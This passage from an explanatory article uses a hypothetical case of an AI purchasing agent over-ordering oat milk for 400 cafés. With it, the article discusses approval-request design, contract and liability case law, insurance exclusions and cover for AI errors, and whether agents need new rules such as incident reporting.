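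The approval request should also include enough detail to reveal a mistake. A café manager who sees "Order 40 units of oat milk?" would approve it, since 40 is the usual number. "Order 480 cartons for $1,440, 12 times your last order?" would expose the mistake. The agent could also skip approval for routine orders below the spending limit, so that managers see fewer requests and have more reason to read each one. Tencent's coding agent already works somewhat like this. It can read files freely but needs approval to change them.

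### Contracts and court rulings

In law, an "agent" is usually a person or company with authority to act for someone else. Software isn't a legal person, so courts generally treat it as a tool of whoever uses it. Almost every American state has adopted a model law under which programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. The same law lets individuals undo some mistakes they make while dealing with another party's program, such as a typing error on a website that offered no chance to correct it. This protection doesn't cover a business whose own program made the mistake.

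The café could argue that the supplier knew the order was a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a similar argument in 2020, after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The trading platform, Quoine, had reversed the trades, but the court held that doing so broke its contract. The court decided whether the other side knew of the mistake mainly by looking at what that side's programmer had known. On that approach, the café would have a weak case if the supplier's software accepted the order automatically, and a stronger one if an employee noticed the mistake and said nothing.

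Companies can't easily avoid responsibility by blaming the software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved wrong information rather than a purchase, but the same reasoning would make it hard for a café to disown an order.

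A vendor can sometimes be liable too. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday on the theory that its screening software made the company an agent of the employers using it. The ruling didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

The cafés' main claim against their vendor would be under contract. Software contracts often limit damages to the fees the customer has paid. If the agent costs $50 a month and the limit is a year's fees, each café could recover at most $600 of its $1,320 loss. The EU's new Product Liability Directive wouldn't help, because it compensates individuals and doesn't cover purely financial losses.

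### How insurers are responding

Ordinary business insurance may not cover the rest. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage to others, and cyber insurance often applies only after a security breach. The purchasing agent used valid credentials and stayed within its permissions, so an insurer could argue that no breach occurred.

Some insurers are also adding explicit exclusions for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and management policies. Other companies are selling insurance for AI. Armilla began selling cover for AI errors through Lloyd's of London in 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its insurance to an audit of the agent.

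Insurers worry most about shared faults. In 2025, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of losses from one AI provider's mistake. The oat milk error is a small example, with 400 claims on the same morning. An insurer could limit that risk by requiring a spending cap for each café and a way to stop the agent across all accounts.

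Interface suggests insurance like Britain's for self-driving cars, in which the insurer pays the victim first. That would spare each café a lawsuit over $1,320. But it would be harder to price than car insurance, because insurers have few public records of losses caused by agents and no common measure of how much agents are used.

### Existing law or new rules?

One view is that agents need no law of their own, because a person or company always deploys them and existing rules already cover what that deployer does. A bank must follow banking law whether a clerk or an agent makes a payment. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* notes that data protection regulators in France, Britain and Spain have already commented on agents. Sector regulators also know which mistakes matter in their field. From December 2027, the EU AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to agents that screen job applicants, but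 generally not to agents that buy milk.

This view works well for a single wrong order. The café chose the agent, can set a spending limit, and can sue the vendor if the software was faulty. Requiring government approval for every agent would be slow and expensive, and the approval would be out of date if a customer changed the agent's tools the next day.

The case for separate rules is stronger when one fault affects many users. Each café sees only its own order, and none can inspect the model or the vendor's other accounts. The supplier may not know that an agent placed the orders, and the vendor doesn't have to warn anyone else. Sector regulators might each receive a few complaints without realizing that the complaints had the same cause.

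Closing those gaps requires fairly narrow rules on identification, logs and incident reports, which could apply in every sector without requiring advance approval. The reporting threshold could depend on the number of accounts affected as well as the money lost. If an agent ordered too much milk for one café, the café could settle the matter with its supplier, but a vendor whose agent made the same mistake in 400 accounts would have to report it.
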